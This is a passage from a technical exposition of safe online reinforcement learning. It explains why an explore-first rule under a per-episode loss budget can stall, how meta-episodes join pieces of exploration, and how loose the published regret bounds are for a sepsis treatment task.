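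In the app formulation, the number of moments of risk doesn't depend on how the app spends its budget that day, since the evening comes whether or not the app sent a message in the morning. In the corridor, by contrast, a learner has to spend budget on the first two steps to reach the third. If it saves its budget at step 1, it follows the baseline out of the corridor and usually has no later step to spend it on.

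### How well established the failure is

Xu and colleagues argue informally that the explore-first rule can make regret grow linearly, but they don't prove a lower bound, and their published experiments don't compare the rule with meta-episodes. The corridor example shows that linear regret is possible, because the same arithmetic holds for any number of episodes, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are. A useful lower bound would also have to apply to tasks that meet the assumptions behind the meta-episode guarantee. Otherwise, it might show only that explore-first fails on tasks harder than those the guarantee covers.

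Some experimental evidence suggests that the timing of exploration matters. Pîslar and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari video games, letting them switch between exploring and pursuing the score. In a comparison that changed only the mode in which each episode began, starting with exploration reliably improved the results in some games and harmed them in others. They note that a learner has usually visited the opening states many times already, which favours exploring later. But in some tasks, the first moves determine which situations can arise, as in the strategy game StarCraft, where players decide early what to build. The corridor is a task of this second type. The agents in the experiment had no limit on their losses and could begin exploring again later in the episode, so the results don't show that a permanent gap would form.

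Li and colleagues observed linear regret under a limit on each episode when they ran an earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, on a small random task with four states, two actions and three steps. The algorithm followed the baseline throughout because it explored too little to identify any other policy as safe. Their own two algorithms did move away from the baseline on the same task. A limit on each episode can therefore stop learning in practice, but explore-first fails differently, because it leaves the baseline in every episode and returns too soon.

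### Signs in the logs

The limit itself gives no warning, since the learner in the corridor keeps to it in every episode. Nor does the total amount of exploration. Pîslar and colleagues found that the overall share of exploratory steps was not enough to predict how well an agent did. The counts have to be separated by step and by state, as in this log of 1,000 explore-first episodes in the original corridor:

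| Step | State | Exploratory actions | Baseline actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | First corridor state | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | Second corridor state | 0 | 1,000 |
| 4 | Third corridor state | 0 | 0 |

The first sign is the sudden drop in exploratory actions after step 2. Liu and colleagues measure this kind of unevenness by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the highest probability of treatment to the lowest, then dividing by the number of moments of risk. The result is zero if all the probabilities are equal and grows without limit as the lowest one approaches zero. The same ratio can be calculated for exploration from the share of exploratory actions at each step, and in the corridor it is infinite by step 3.

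An uneven profile can also occur without coverage bias, because the optimistic policy may choose the same actions as the baseline late in the episode, leaving nothing to explore there. To distinguish the two cases, the learner should record what the optimistic policy would have done at every step, including those after the baseline has taken over. If the two policies choose different actions at step 3 in all 1,000 episodes and the optimistic action's count never rises, the interruption is the cause.

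The step at which the baseline takes over shows whether the problem is temporary. In the milder corridor, where walking earned 0.25, this step moved from 3 to 4 in the sixth episode, and by the twentieth the learner could open the door. In the original corridor, it is always 3. Pîslar and colleagues use a plot that would make this easy to see, with one row per episode and a coloured bar for each period of exploration. Under a lasting bias, every row would have a bar at the left edge, and the bars would end at about the same step from the first hundred episodes to the last. If the takeover step has stopped changing, that deserves attention even if the deficit is always within the budget.

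The most direct sign of this distortion is a late state in which only baseline actions appear, which a high visit count can hide. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) gives an example from weight-loss treatment. Patients who lose a lot of weight early and have no side effects may be common, but if almost none of them stop treatment at six months, the records can't be used to estimate what stopping would do for them. When such gaps occur only at later decisions, the data are informative up to that point. Similarly, the corridor log supports good estimates for the first two steps but none for the door.

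Reweighting the records can't fill such a gap. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating new policies from old data, explains that the data contain no information about an action's reward in situations where the recorded policy never took that action. Common remedies, such as dropping the cases without comparable data, make the estimates more stable but usually change which population they describe. A hospital's estimates, for example, could leave out the patients whose late treatment is in doubt. Only new episodes in which the learner takes the missing action can supply the information.

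These checks are most useful while the learner is still running, because its designers can still change the rule. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) propose a framework for planning before a trial and monitoring in real time. They illustrate it with Oralytics, a trial that has used a learning algorithm since 2023 to personalise support for people at risk of dental disease. In a trial with a limit on each episode, staff could also monitor the fallback step and the counts of untried actions.

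## Building a meta-episode step by step

The explore-first learner in the corridor would get further if it remembered the state in which it had stopped. In later episodes it could follow the baseline until that state came up again, and explore from there with a fresh budget. Xu and colleagues build their meta-episodes in this way. (The word has another meaning in meta-reinforcement learning. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), a meta-episode is a series of complete attempts at a search task, each of which draws on the ones before.)

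### The procedure

*Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning* gives the algorithm. For one meta-episode, the learner goes through these steps:

1. It computes the optimistic policy and keeps it unchanged until the meta-episode is complete. The target state is at first the state in which every episode starts.
2. Before each episode, it re-estimates the baseline from all the data so far and sets the deficit to zero.
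3. It follows the baseline until the episode reaches the target state. In the first episode this happens immediately.
4. From the target state onwards, it follows the optimistic policy and adds the loss from each action to the deficit.
5. If the deficit passes η/2, it stops exploring and records the state it is now in as the new target. The baseline handles the rest of the episode.
6. If an episode ends without reaching the target, the learner keeps the same target and tries again in the next one.
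7. Once it has taken H exploratory actions in total, it joins the pieces in order and starts a new meta-episode. Any exploratory actions beyond H are left out.

If the deficit never passes η/2 in the first episode, that episode is a complete run of the optimistic policy, and the meta-episode ends there. Otherwise, the number of pieces depends on how quickly the deficit grows. Each piece contains at least one exploratory action because it starts with a deficit of zero.

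### The corridor again

In the corridor, the horizon is 5, the budget is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.4. Suppose the baseline drifts into the second corridor state in 10 per cent of episodes, arriving at step 3, and that there is nothing left to decide behind the door. A typical meta-episode then looks like this:

| Episode | What happens | Deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learner walks on twice and breaks off in the second corridor state, where the baseline turns off | 0.6 |
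| 2 to 10 | The baseline never enters the second corridor state | 0 |
| 11 | The baseline drifts into the second corridor state. The learner walks on, opens the door and takes one last action behind it | At most 0.4 |

With a 10 per cent chance of success in each episode, the learner needs ten further episodes on average, including the successful one. In about 12 per cent of cases, the wait is longer than 20 episodes. When the learner resumes, it starts without a deficit, so it can open the door with at least half its budget left.

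The joined run consists of two steps from episode 1 and three from episode 11. It passes through the start, the three corridor states and the state behind the door, and the learner took the optimistic action in each.

If the door is worthless, the two pieces lose 0.6 and 0.4, for a total of 1.0, the same as an uninterrupted run of the optimistic policy would have lost in a single episode. Like the uninterrupted learner, this one stops trying the door after about 25 such runs and loses 25 in total. But it spreads that loss over about 275 episodes and never loses more than 0.6 in any of them. The explore-first learner would lose 165 over the same number of episodes without ever opening the door.

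If the door is worth 2, waiting also loses reward, because each baseline episode earns 1.0 while the best policy would earn 2. With a bonus of 5/√N subtracted for uncertainty, the pessimistic value of walking to the door reaches 1.0 after 25 openings. Soon after that, if not earlier, the re-estimated baseline walks to the door itself, and the limit no longer prevents this.

### The switching rule in symbols

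The learner has to remember two things during an episode. One is the target state g, which it replaces with the empty symbol ∅ once it has reached the target. The other is the tracked deficit ζ. Each episode begins with ζ = 0 and with g set to the current target. Let π⁺ be the optimistic policy and π⁻ the baseline. At step t, in state s, the learner does the following:

- If s = g, it sets g = ∅.
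- If g = ∅ and ζ ≤ η/2, it takes the action a = π⁺(s) and adds V⁺ₜ(s) − Q⁻ₜ(s, a) to ζ.
- Otherwise it takes the action π⁻(s) and leaves ζ as it is.

V⁺ is a high estimate of the baseline's value, and Q⁻ is a low estimate of what the learner would get by taking action a and then returning to the baseline.

The order of these instructions matters. In the formulas printed in *Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning*, the learner clears the target only after acting in the target state, so the baseline would choose the action there too. The paper's text instead describes switching to the optimistic policy at the target state itself, as the method requires. A learner programmed literally from the formulas would turn off in the second corridor state every time and never see the door.

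### Uncertainty uses up the budget too

The learner has to assume the largest loss that the data allow, so it compares a high estimate, V⁺, with a low one, Q⁻. It already has Q⁻, the pessimistic values from which it derives the baseline. To get V⁺, it works backwards once more with the bonus added to each reward, calculating the value of following π⁻ without searching for a better policy.

As long as the confidence bounds hold, V⁺ is at least the baseline's true value and Q⁻ is at most the true Q, so V⁺ − Q⁻ is at least the true loss. This difference is also never negative, so the tracker can omit the maximum with zero that appears in the definition of the reward deficit.

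Suppose a patient is at the last step of treatment. The baseline's action has an estimated reward of 0.50 with a bonus of 0.10, and the optimistic policy's action has an estimated reward of 0.45 with a bonus of 0.20. Then V⁺ = 0.60 and Q⁻ = 0.25, so the learner adds 0.35 to the deficit. Only 0.05 of this is estimated loss. The other 0.30 is uncertainty about the two actions. At earlier steps, the learner also adds uncertainty about everything that may follow. With a threshold of 0.4, a single action like this nearly ends exploration for the patient, even if it does no harm.

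The formula counts a possible loss even when the two policies agree. If both choose the action with the reward of 0.50, it gives 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, although making the same choice as the baseline cannot do worse than the baseline. A designer can safely set this loss to zero in these cases, because V(s) and Q(s, a) are then equal by definition. In a hospital where the optimistic policy mostly agrees with standard treatment, this change could make the pieces much longer.

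The tracked deficit can also jump past η in a single step if the action is very uncertain. Xu and colleagues assume that no single action has a true loss above η/2, but their proof applies this bound to the tracked loss, which can be larger. The guarantee still holds because the last exploratory action starts from a true deficit of at most η/2 and adds a true loss of at most η/2.

The size of the bonus is a more serious practical problem. Xu and colleagues use 4H√(SL/N), where L is again a logarithm. Azar and colleagues avoid a factor for the number of states by bounding errors only in the fixed optimal values. The baseline's values change with the data, so Xu and colleagues bound the error in the whole estimated distribution of next states, which adds a factor of √S.

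For the hospital with 10,000 patients, this bonus is about 1,309/√N. To keep the charge for a harmless action at the last step below 0.4, both bonuses would have to fall to 0.2, which takes about 43 million visits to each state-action pair. The hospital's records contain an average of 500 visits per pair. With the published constants, the learner would break off after every exploratory action, and each meta-episode would need ten pieces. Anyone who uses the method on a problem of this size has to choose smaller bonuses than the proof allows and check by other means that the tracked deficit is still high enough.

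### Which data feed which policy

The learner keeps two sets of records. One contains every step of every episode, and the learner uses it to estimate the baseline, V⁺ and Q⁻ before each new episode. The other contains only the joined runs. In the exact version of the algorithm, the optimistic policy depends only on the second set, and the learner recomputes the policy only when a meta-episode is complete.

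This separation simplifies the theory. If each joined run is equivalent to one uninterrupted run, then an algorithm that learns only from joined runs computes the same kind of policy from the same kind of data as UCBVI does after the same number of ordinary episodes. The regret bound for UCBVI therefore applies to the joined runs without a new proof.

It also wastes most of the data. In the corridor, eleven episodes produce 55 recorded steps, but only five of those steps reach the optimistic policy. In the hospital, baseline data from a thousand patients may show that tapering the vasopressor in the recovering state is worth 1.3. If tapering appears only twice in the joined runs, the optimistic policy still treats its value as nearly unknown, and the learner may use up a patient's budget estimating it again.

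Xu and colleagues note in a footnote that the learner can use all the data in practice. Its sequence of optimistic policies then differs from the one UCBVI would produce, so the existing theorem doesn't cover it. A similar regret bound seems likely, though it would need its own proof. The joined run still has the right distribution for whatever optimistic policy the learner fixed at the beginning, so the exploration reaches the same late states as before. The extra visits can only raise the counts and shrink the bonuses, and under the Markov assumption they are also fair samples of what follows each action.

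Even a learner that uses all the data should not update the optimistic policy during a meta-episode. If it did, the early and late steps of the joined run would come from different policies. The later pieces might continue a plan the learner has already given up.

### Why the joined run is equivalent to an uninterrupted one

Xu and colleagues call the joined run "mathematically equivalent" to a full episode under the optimistic policy but don't give a proof, though a short one is possible. Let x₁, x₂, …, x_H be the states of the joined run.

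1. The joined run begins in the usual starting state, like any uninterrupted run.
2. In state xⱼ, the learner takes the optimistic action aⱼ. The next state is y with probability P(y | xⱼ, aⱼ). By the Markov assumption, nothing that happened earlier changes this probability.
3. The learner then decides whether to go on exploring. It bases the decision on the tracked deficit, which depends only on past states and actions and on estimates from earlier episodes. The state y has already occurred, so the decision can't affect it.
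4. If the learner goes on, the next state in the joined run is y. If it breaks off, y becomes the target, and the next piece begins only when some later episode reaches y. The next state in the joined run is y either way.
5. The learner takes the next optimistic action in y, and the argument repeats from step 2. It makes no difference how the later episode came to y or how many episodes failed to get there.

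The probability of a given joined run is therefore P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) · P(x₃ | x₂, a₂) · … · P(x_H | x_{H−1}, a_{H−1}), the same as in a single uninterrupted episode.

Step 3 would fail if the learner could see a piece's result before deciding whether to keep it. In the recovering state, 30 per cent of patients relapse after the learner stops the vasopressor. If the learner discarded the pieces that ended in relapse and tried again, the joined runs would contain no relapses, and stopping the drug would look far better than it is.

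*Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2016) proves a closely related result about using only old records to estimate how a learning algorithm would behave with real students or patients. Its simplest method sorts the recorded transitions into queues, one for each combination of state and action. Whenever the algorithm takes an action, it receives the next entry from the matching queue and moves to the state recorded there. One simulated run can therefore contain steps from many students, yet the paper proves that each step has the distribution the algorithm would have met in live use, given everything that came before it. A meta-episode joins steps from different people for the same reason, but the learner waits for a new person to arrive in the right state instead of searching old records.

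### Giving up on a target brings the bias back

The proof assumes that the learner keeps looking for a target until it finds it, so it doesn't cover a learner that drops a slow target and starts a new meta-episode. Mandel and colleagues explain why the equivalent shortcut fails in their setting. In their example, the start leads to either of two states with equal probability. In one state, the policy that produced the records almost never took the action that the new algorithm chooses, so the queue of records for that action soon runs out. If the evaluator discarded every run that reached an empty queue and started another, nearly all the remaining runs would go through the other state. Their method therefore ends the whole test at the first empty queue.

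Coverage bias can also occur with meta-episodes. Suppose exploration stops in a common state half of the time and in a rare state half of the time. The baseline reaches the common state in 50 per cent of episodes and the rare one in 1 per cent. If the learner stops trying after 20 episodes, it almost always finds the common state but finds the rare one only 18 per cent of the time. The rare state then appears in about 15 per cent of the completed runs instead of 50 per cent. The completed runs therefore underrepresent the states that the baseline seldom visits, which are the ones the meta-episode was meant to reach.

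Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the task is ergodic, so that every target eventually comes up. A designer who can't assume this should at least record each abandoned target to show where the joined runs are no longer representative.

A fixed end date has a weaker effect of the same kind. When the trial stops, the meta-episode in progress is more likely to be one with a rare target, because those take longer. The average over completed meta-episodes is therefore slightly biased towards those that finished quickly. Mandel and colleagues describe this effect for their queues. Each step has the correct distribution given the past, but the average result can be biased because some runs are more likely than others to last long enough to count. Only one meta-episode can be unfinished at a time, so the effect matters little once hundreds are complete.

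The proof also depends on the Markov assumption. If the baseline's patients differed in some way that nobody measured, the joined run would combine parts of episodes from different kinds of patients, and more data would not reveal the mistake. Mandel and colleagues have a second method that accepts or rejects whole episodes. It doesn't need this assumption, but it works poorly on long episodes. A meta-episode needs the assumption because it joins episodes partway through.

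### Transitions that depend on the step

The learner may stop at step 3 of one episode and resume at step 2 or step 5 of another. The proof allows this because the transition probabilities P do not depend on the step. Madhow and colleagues pictured a separate tape of next states for each combination of step, state and action. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Undiscounted Discrete and Continuous Markov Decision Processes* (2018) needs only one tape for each state-action pair. If the transitions depended on the step, a learner that resumed at a different step would read next states from the wrong tape.

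Suppose someone unlocks the door in the corridor only at step 4. An uninterrupted run of the optimistic policy reaches the door at step 4 and finds it unlocked. If the learner instead breaks off at step 3, as before, the baseline may happen to enter the second corridor state at step 2 of a later episode. The learner then continues from there and tries the door at step 3, while it is still locked. The joined run therefore includes a locked door, which no uninterrupted run of this policy would find.

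The remedy is to make the step part of the state. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) study limits on expected cost in every episode, using a setting where each state belongs to only one step. They point out that any task with a fixed horizon fits this form if it has a separate copy of each state for every step. The target then becomes "second corridor state at step 3", and the learner can resume only when the baseline reaches that corridor state at step 3.

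Exact matching makes the wait longer. If half of the baseline's accidents happen at step 2 and half at step 3, the target comes up in 5 per cent of episodes instead of 10, and the learner waits 20 episodes on average. There is also more to learn, because the hospital's 50 states become 500 and the learner can no longer combine visits to the same state at different steps. This may still be worthwhile in sepsis treatment if the first hours differ from later ones. The learner needs fewer episodes if the state includes only the part of the timing that matters, such as whether the patient is in the first day of treatment, and any step within that period counts as a match.

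### Two step counts

UCBVI plans for the steps remaining in a fixed-length episode, so even when the transitions never change, its optimistic policy may choose one action in a state at step 3 and another in the same state at step 5. A learner that resumes partway through an episode therefore has to choose whether to count steps from the start of the current episode or from the start of the joined run.

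In the corridor, the learner stops exploring after two actions, so its next exploratory action is the third in the joined run, with three steps left. Suppose the baseline reaches the second corridor state at step 5, the last of the episode. There is no time to reach the door within the episode, so the best choice by that count is to turn off and earn 0.4, whereas the learner should walk on if it counts steps in the joined run.

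The equivalence proof holds only if the learner counts steps along the joined run. The third action must be the one the optimistic policy would take at step 3, or the joined run is not a run of that policy. If the learner counted steps within the episode instead, it would turn off, and the joined run would again contain no visit to the door. The published formulas index the optimistic policy by the step of the current episode. In the regret proof, however, Xu and colleagues relabel the steps of the joined run from 1 to H and treat them as a UCBVI episode, which is correct only if the learner chose its actions using that numbering.

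The deficit measures what this patient stands to lose in the time that remains, so V⁺ and Q⁻ must refer to the actual step of the episode. A correct program therefore passes the position in the joined run to the optimistic policy and the step of the episode to the tracker.

At step 5, the learner gives up a guaranteed 0.4 to make the first move of a plan that this episode is too short to complete. The tracker counts the loss, so the limit still holds, but the patient gains nothing from the risk. The learner can avoid some of these cases by ignoring the target when too few steps remain and waiting for an episode that reaches it earlier. This lengthens the wait but doesn't bias the joined run, because the decision depends only on the time, not on what happens afterwards.

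The learner also needs a rule for an episode that ends while it is still exploring, because the published procedure sets a new target only when the baseline takes over. The natural target is the state that followed the last action. If nobody recorded that state, the learner can target the state before the last action and repeat the action with another patient. Leaving out the unrecorded result is harmless if it is missing only because the episode reached its horizon. But if it is missing because the patient died or went home early, the joined runs would lose those outcomes, so the hospital has to record them as separate states.

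## What the guarantee promises and what it costs

Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about a learner that builds meta-episodes. Under Theorem 4.1, the reward deficit stays within the budget η at every step of every episode with high probability. Under Theorem 4.3, expected regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, N, up to logarithmic factors, as it does for UCBVI. Theorem 4.1 has a short proof and assumes little about the task. Theorem 4.3 assumes much more, and for a task the size of the paper's sepsis simulation, its bound is billions of times larger than the largest possible loss.

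### What the task must be like

The regret theorem requires every policy to reach every state quickly. Let T^π(s′, s) be the number of steps that policy π needs to get from state s′ to a different state s. Assumption 2.2 is

E[T^π(s′, s)] ≤ H/2 for every policy π and every pair of different states.

The ergodicity condition has to cover all policies because the learner relies on the baseline to bring it to the target state, and the baseline changes with the data.

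The condition also limits the number of states. A waiting time that averages H/2 exceeds H at most half the time, so every policy would reach any given state within H steps with probability at least one half. On average, it would then visit at least half of all the states in H steps. But H steps lead to at most H new states, so the task can't have many more than 2H states. The sepsis task has 750 states and only 20 steps, in which the average patient would have to pass through at least 375 different states. The regret theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply there.

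Both theorems also require that no single exploratory action costs too much. Assumption 2.3 is

V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ η/2 for every policy, state, action and step.

The left-hand side is the loss that counts towards the deficit, and this condition must also hold for every policy that might become the baseline. In the corridor, the budget is 0.8 and no action loses more than 0.4 against the original baseline. But if the door is worth 2 and the re-estimated baseline policy is to walk to it, turning off at the start loses 1.0, so a single exploratory action could exceed the budget.

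### Why the budget holds

The threshold of η/2 follows from Assumption 2.3. If no action can add more than c to the deficit, the threshold can be at most η − c, which is η/2 when c = η/2. If a single action could add η to the deficit, the threshold would be zero, and the learner would have to stop after the first action with any loss. If the designer knows that no action adds more than η/10, the threshold can rise to 0.9η, which makes the pieces of each meta-episode longer.

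The proof mainly has to show that V⁺ and Q⁻ are valid bounds, so that the tracker never underestimates a loss. Lemma 4.2 shows that, with high probability, they are valid for all states, actions, steps and episodes at once. It works backwards from the end of the episode, where all values are zero. If the bounds hold at one step, the errors in the estimated transitions and rewards at the previous step add up to at most 2H√(SL/n) + 2√(L/n), where n is the number of visits. The bonus, 4H√(SL/n), is at least as large, so the bounds hold there too. When the bounds hold, the last exploratory action starts from a true deficit of at most η/2 and adds at most another η/2, so the total never exceeds η.

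This proof does not assume ergodicity, so the limit holds even in a task where the target state never recurs. The learner may then stop learning, but it doesn't endanger anyone. The probability needs a small correction, because in the appendix the chance that some confidence bound fails comes to 2δ, twice what the definition of the limit allows. Running the algorithm with δ/2 in place of δ fixes this.

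### Splitting the regret

Suppose a meta-episode takes Nₘ episodes, and let V* be the optimal value of the starting state. The best policy would earn Nₘ · V* in that time. The learner earns some reward in the steps that form the joined run and some in all the other steps, so its regret is

(V* − reward in the joined run) + ((Nₘ − 1) · V* − reward in the other steps).

The first bracket is, on average, the regret of one UCBVI episode, because the joined run has the same distribution as an uninterrupted one. Its sum over all meta-episodes satisfies the bound that Azar and colleagues proved for UCBVI (Lemma 4.4). Xu and colleagues use a crude estimate for the second bracket, which is at most H(Nₘ − 1) because V* is at most H and rewards are never negative.

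This estimate can be far too high. In the corridor, where H is 5, a typical meta-episode takes 11 episodes, so the estimate is 5 × 10 = 50. If the door is worth 2, the best policy would earn 20 in ten episodes. The learner earns about 10 outside the joined run, so the true figure is about 10. If the door is worthless, the baseline is the best policy and the true figure is zero.

But the estimate is also zero when Nₘ = 1. The rest of the proof therefore has to show that most meta-episodes eventually consist of a single episode.

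### Why meta-episodes shrink

When a meta-episode takes more than one episode, at least one of the following is true of each of them:

- The deficit reaches η/2 and exploration stops.
- The learner explores for at least H/4 steps.
- The learner doesn't reach the target state in the first 3H/4 steps.

No other case is possible, because a learner that reaches the target in time has at least H/4 steps left and either explores in all of them or stops due to the deficit.

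The meta-episode is complete after H exploratory steps, so at most four episodes can contain H/4 of them. The number of failed searches depends on how many successful ones the meta-episode needs. The remaining episodes are those in which the deficit reaches η/2. The learner's uncertainty limits their number, which is the key to the proof.

Every loss that counts towards a deficit occurs in a step of the joined run, so if k episodes each build up a deficit of η/2, the tracked losses along the run add up to at least k · η/2. Lemma 4.5 bounds these losses by the gap between an optimistic value and a pessimistic one. The optimistic value is that of the optimistic policy when every uncertain quantity is as high as the data allow. The pessimistic value is that of taking the same action and then returning to the baseline. With a threshold of η/2 = 0.4, a total gap of 2.0 along the joined run allows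 at most five such episodes, and a gap of 0.9 allows two. If the gap is only 0.3, the learner never has to stop, and the first episode is the whole meta-episode.

The gap shrinks with data for the same reason that UCBVI's regret does. Both values in the gap begin with the same action, so its estimated reward cancels out. This leaves two bonuses, some estimation error and the gap at the next state. At that state, the baseline takes the action with the highest pessimistic value, which is at least as high as the pessimistic value of the optimistic policy's choice. The argument therefore repeats until the end of the run, leaving a sum of bonuses for state-action pairs the learner has just visited. Over all meta-episodes, Lemma 4.6 bounds the total by 12H²S√(ALHN). This bound grows only with √N, so the average gap per episode falls towards zero.

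The argument depends on re-estimating the baseline. If the hospital always used its original policy as the baseline, then in the corridor with a door worth 2, each step towards the door would count as a loss of 0.3 however much data the learner had. Every meta-episode would still take about 11 episodes, and regret would stay at about 0.9 per episode. Re-estimating the baseline removes this loss once the learner has learned from the data what the door is worth.

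### Does the search bound cover every search?

The search for the target relies on Assumption 2.2. If the average waiting time is at most H/2, the chance of waiting longer than 3H/4 is at most (H/2)/(3H/4) = 2/3. Each episode therefore finds the target in time with probability at least 1/3, whatever happened in earlier episodes. Lemma 4.7 allows 6 ln(1/δ) episodes for a search, which is 18 when δ = 0.05. The probability that all 18 fail is at most (2/3)¹⁸, or about 0.0007.

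This is a comfortable margin for one search, but a long trial may contain thousands. In 10,000 searches, about seven could take longer than 18 episodes. In the main text, Xu and colleagues include finding the target in a reasonable number of episodes among the conditions of their high-probability event, but their definition in the appendix includes only the confidence bounds. The proof of Lemma 4.7 covers a single search, and the later steps do not extend it to all meta-episodes at once.

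The gap is easy to fix. To cover up to 50,000 searches with a total failure probability of 0.05, each search may fail with a probability of one in a million, which requires 35 episodes instead of 18. But bounding expected regret doesn't require such a guarantee. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least 1/3, a search takes at most three episodes on average, and a few very long searches don't change that. Xu and colleagues bound the length of a meta-episode by 30 ln(1/δ) times the number of episodes that use up the threshold. Using the average search length instead lowers that factor from about 90, at δ = 0.05, to 15.

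The smaller factor also makes up for two mistakes in the constants. The last line of the regret proof omits the factor ln(1/δ), and without it the printed constant is large enough only if δ is above about 0.15. Lemma 4.6 omits a factor of 2, since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is close to 2√n. With the average search length and the missing 2, the constant in the final term is 720, which is below the printed 960√2 (about 1,358), so the printed bound still holds, apart from smaller terms.

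### The bound in numbers

With the constants from the paper's first version, Theorem 4.3 bounds the regret by

20HL√(SAHN) + 250H²S²AL² + (960H³S/η) · √(2ALHN),

where L = ln(5SAH²MN) and M is the number of meta-episodes. The first two terms come from the joined runs and the last from all the other steps.

Xu and colleagues summarise the growth rate as H³√(SAT), where T = HN is the total number of steps. This omits a factor of √S/η from the last term, so the full rate is H³S√(AT)/η. The S in the full rate is the product of two factors of √S, one from the larger bonus that a changing baseline requires and the other from adding up the bonuses over all state-action pairs. For the sepsis task, the summary rate is too small by a factor of √750/0.1, or about 274.

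That task has 750 states, 25 actions, 20 steps and 50,000 patients, and Xu and colleagues tested budgets between 0.078 and 0.119. The table uses η = 0.1. L is between 28 and 39, depending on the number of meta-episodes. The table uses 28, which favours the theorem.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for the sepsis task |
|---|---|---|
| Joined runs, part that grows with N | 20HL√(SAHN) | 1.5 billion |
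| Joined runs, nearly fixed part | 250H²S²AL² | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| All other steps | (960H³S/η) · √(2ALHN) | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Largest regret possible with rewards between 0 and 1 | HN | 1 million |

The bound comes to about 3.3 × 10¹⁵, but a learner that earned nothing from any patient would lose at most a million. The last term alone would fall below HN only after about 6 × 10²³ patients. The size of the sepsis task only partly explains this. In a task small enough for Assumption 2.2, with 10 states, two actions, 20 steps and a budget of 1, the last term still falls below HN only after about 6 × 10¹⁶ episodes.

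Xu and colleagues describe what their limit adds as "only a constant factor". This is true of growth with N, because the last term and UCBVI's main term both grow with √N. But for the sepsis task, the last term is about 1.4 million times UCBVI's main term. By contrast, the limit on expected reward that Li and colleagues study adds only a term that, apart from logarithms, doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

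Like the limit on exploration, the two terms that come from UCBVI make the bound uninformative, since each exceeds a million by itself. The tighter analysis by Drago and colleagues reduces their sum to about 4 × 10¹³, which is still 40 million times too large, and UCBVI's bound would fall below HN only after about 7 trillion patients. Drago and colleagues also correct the number of steps after which the main term dominates for the simple version of UCBVI. The correct number is H times the HS³A that Azar and colleagues state, which for the sepsis task means about 210 billion patients instead of 10.5 billion.

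Such a minimum amount of data is called a burn-in cost. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that until fairly recently, much of the theory gave sharp guarantees only above an enormous sample size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed the burn-in cost for tasks whose transitions may differ from step to step. Their version of MVP has regret of the order of √(SAH³N) or HN, whichever is smaller. For the sepsis figures, the first expression is 2.7 million, so even this guarantee is no better than the trivial limit, HN. It starts to improve on that limit at about SAH episodes, here 375,000 patients, or more once logarithmic factors are included.

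No other algorithm could offer a much better guarantee for every task of this size. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove that when transitions don't depend on the step, worst-case regret is at least of the order of H√(SAN). With the sepsis figures, that is about 610,000, ignoring an unstated constant. However, their hardest tasks contain states the learner can never leave, which Assumption 2.2 rules out, so tasks that satisfy the assumption may be easier. Worst-case figures are also a poor guide to regret on a particular task, and Zhang and colleagues note that algorithms often do far better in practice than their guarantees suggest.

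Assumption 2.3 by itself gives a much smaller upper limit on regret. A policy's expected loss per episode, relative to the optimal policy, is the expected sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the episode's steps. The assumption limits each difference to η/2, so no policy can lose more than Hη/2 per episode. With η = 0.1 and 20 steps, this is 1.0 per patient, or 50,000 over the whole trial, even for a learner that never learns. A smaller η lowers this limit but raises the last term of Theorem 4.3, which would fall below the limit only after more than 10²⁶ patients. For tasks that satisfy both assumptions, however, Theorem 4.3 rules out a permanent loss in every episode, which the simple limit can't do because it grows in proportion to N.

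## What the published experiments show

Because the regret bound is so loose, evidence that the method works in practice has to come from simulations. Xu and colleagues reported only theory in their workshop abstract. The abstract of the first full version, *Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning*, adds a test on sepsis. The published paper also covers HIV treatment and stock control.

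| Task | State | Steps per episode | Runs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | One of 750 conditions | 20 | At least 4 | UCBVI and CUCBVI |
| Inventory | Items in stock, at most 5 | 20 | Not stated | UCBVI |
| HIV | Six continuous variables | 200 | At least 9 | Conservative Q-learning and ε-greedy |

The explore-first rule is missing from the last column, so the experiments show how a complete learner behaves but not how much of its performance comes from joining pieces of exploration.

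### Sepsis

The sepsis simulator is built from hospital records and offers 25 treatments in each condition. The learner gathered its first data in 500 warm-up episodes and then treated 50,000 simulated patients, with budgets between 0.078 and 0.119. Xu and colleagues report that the learner improved while performing well against the baseline for every patient, and that CUCBVI exceeded the limit on the reward deficit much more often.

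Xu and colleagues judged CUCBVI and UCBVI on a limit that neither was designed to keep. CUCBVI's violations are unsurprising because Garcelon and colleagues designed it to protect only the running total, and UCBVI has no limit.

The learner in this experiment can't have used the bonus from the proof, 4H√(SL/N). For this task, that bonus stays above the largest possible total reward until a state-action pair has about 336,000 visits. The experiment has only a million online decisions for 18,750 pairs, an average of about 53 visits per pair. Visible learning after 50,000 patients requires a much smaller bonus, so the experiment tests the method's design but not its guarantee.

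Xu and colleagues don't state the scale of their rewards, so it is also hard to say how strict their budgets were. The public simulator in *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) gives some idea. It is based on the records of about 17,000 patients and has 716 states and 25 treatments. The only reward is 1 for a patient who survives, so the value of a policy is its survival rate. The clinicians' estimated policy reaches 0.78 and the best possible policy 0.88. On that scale, a budget of 0.1 would let the learner lower one patient's expected survival by ten percentage points, which equals the gap between those two policies.

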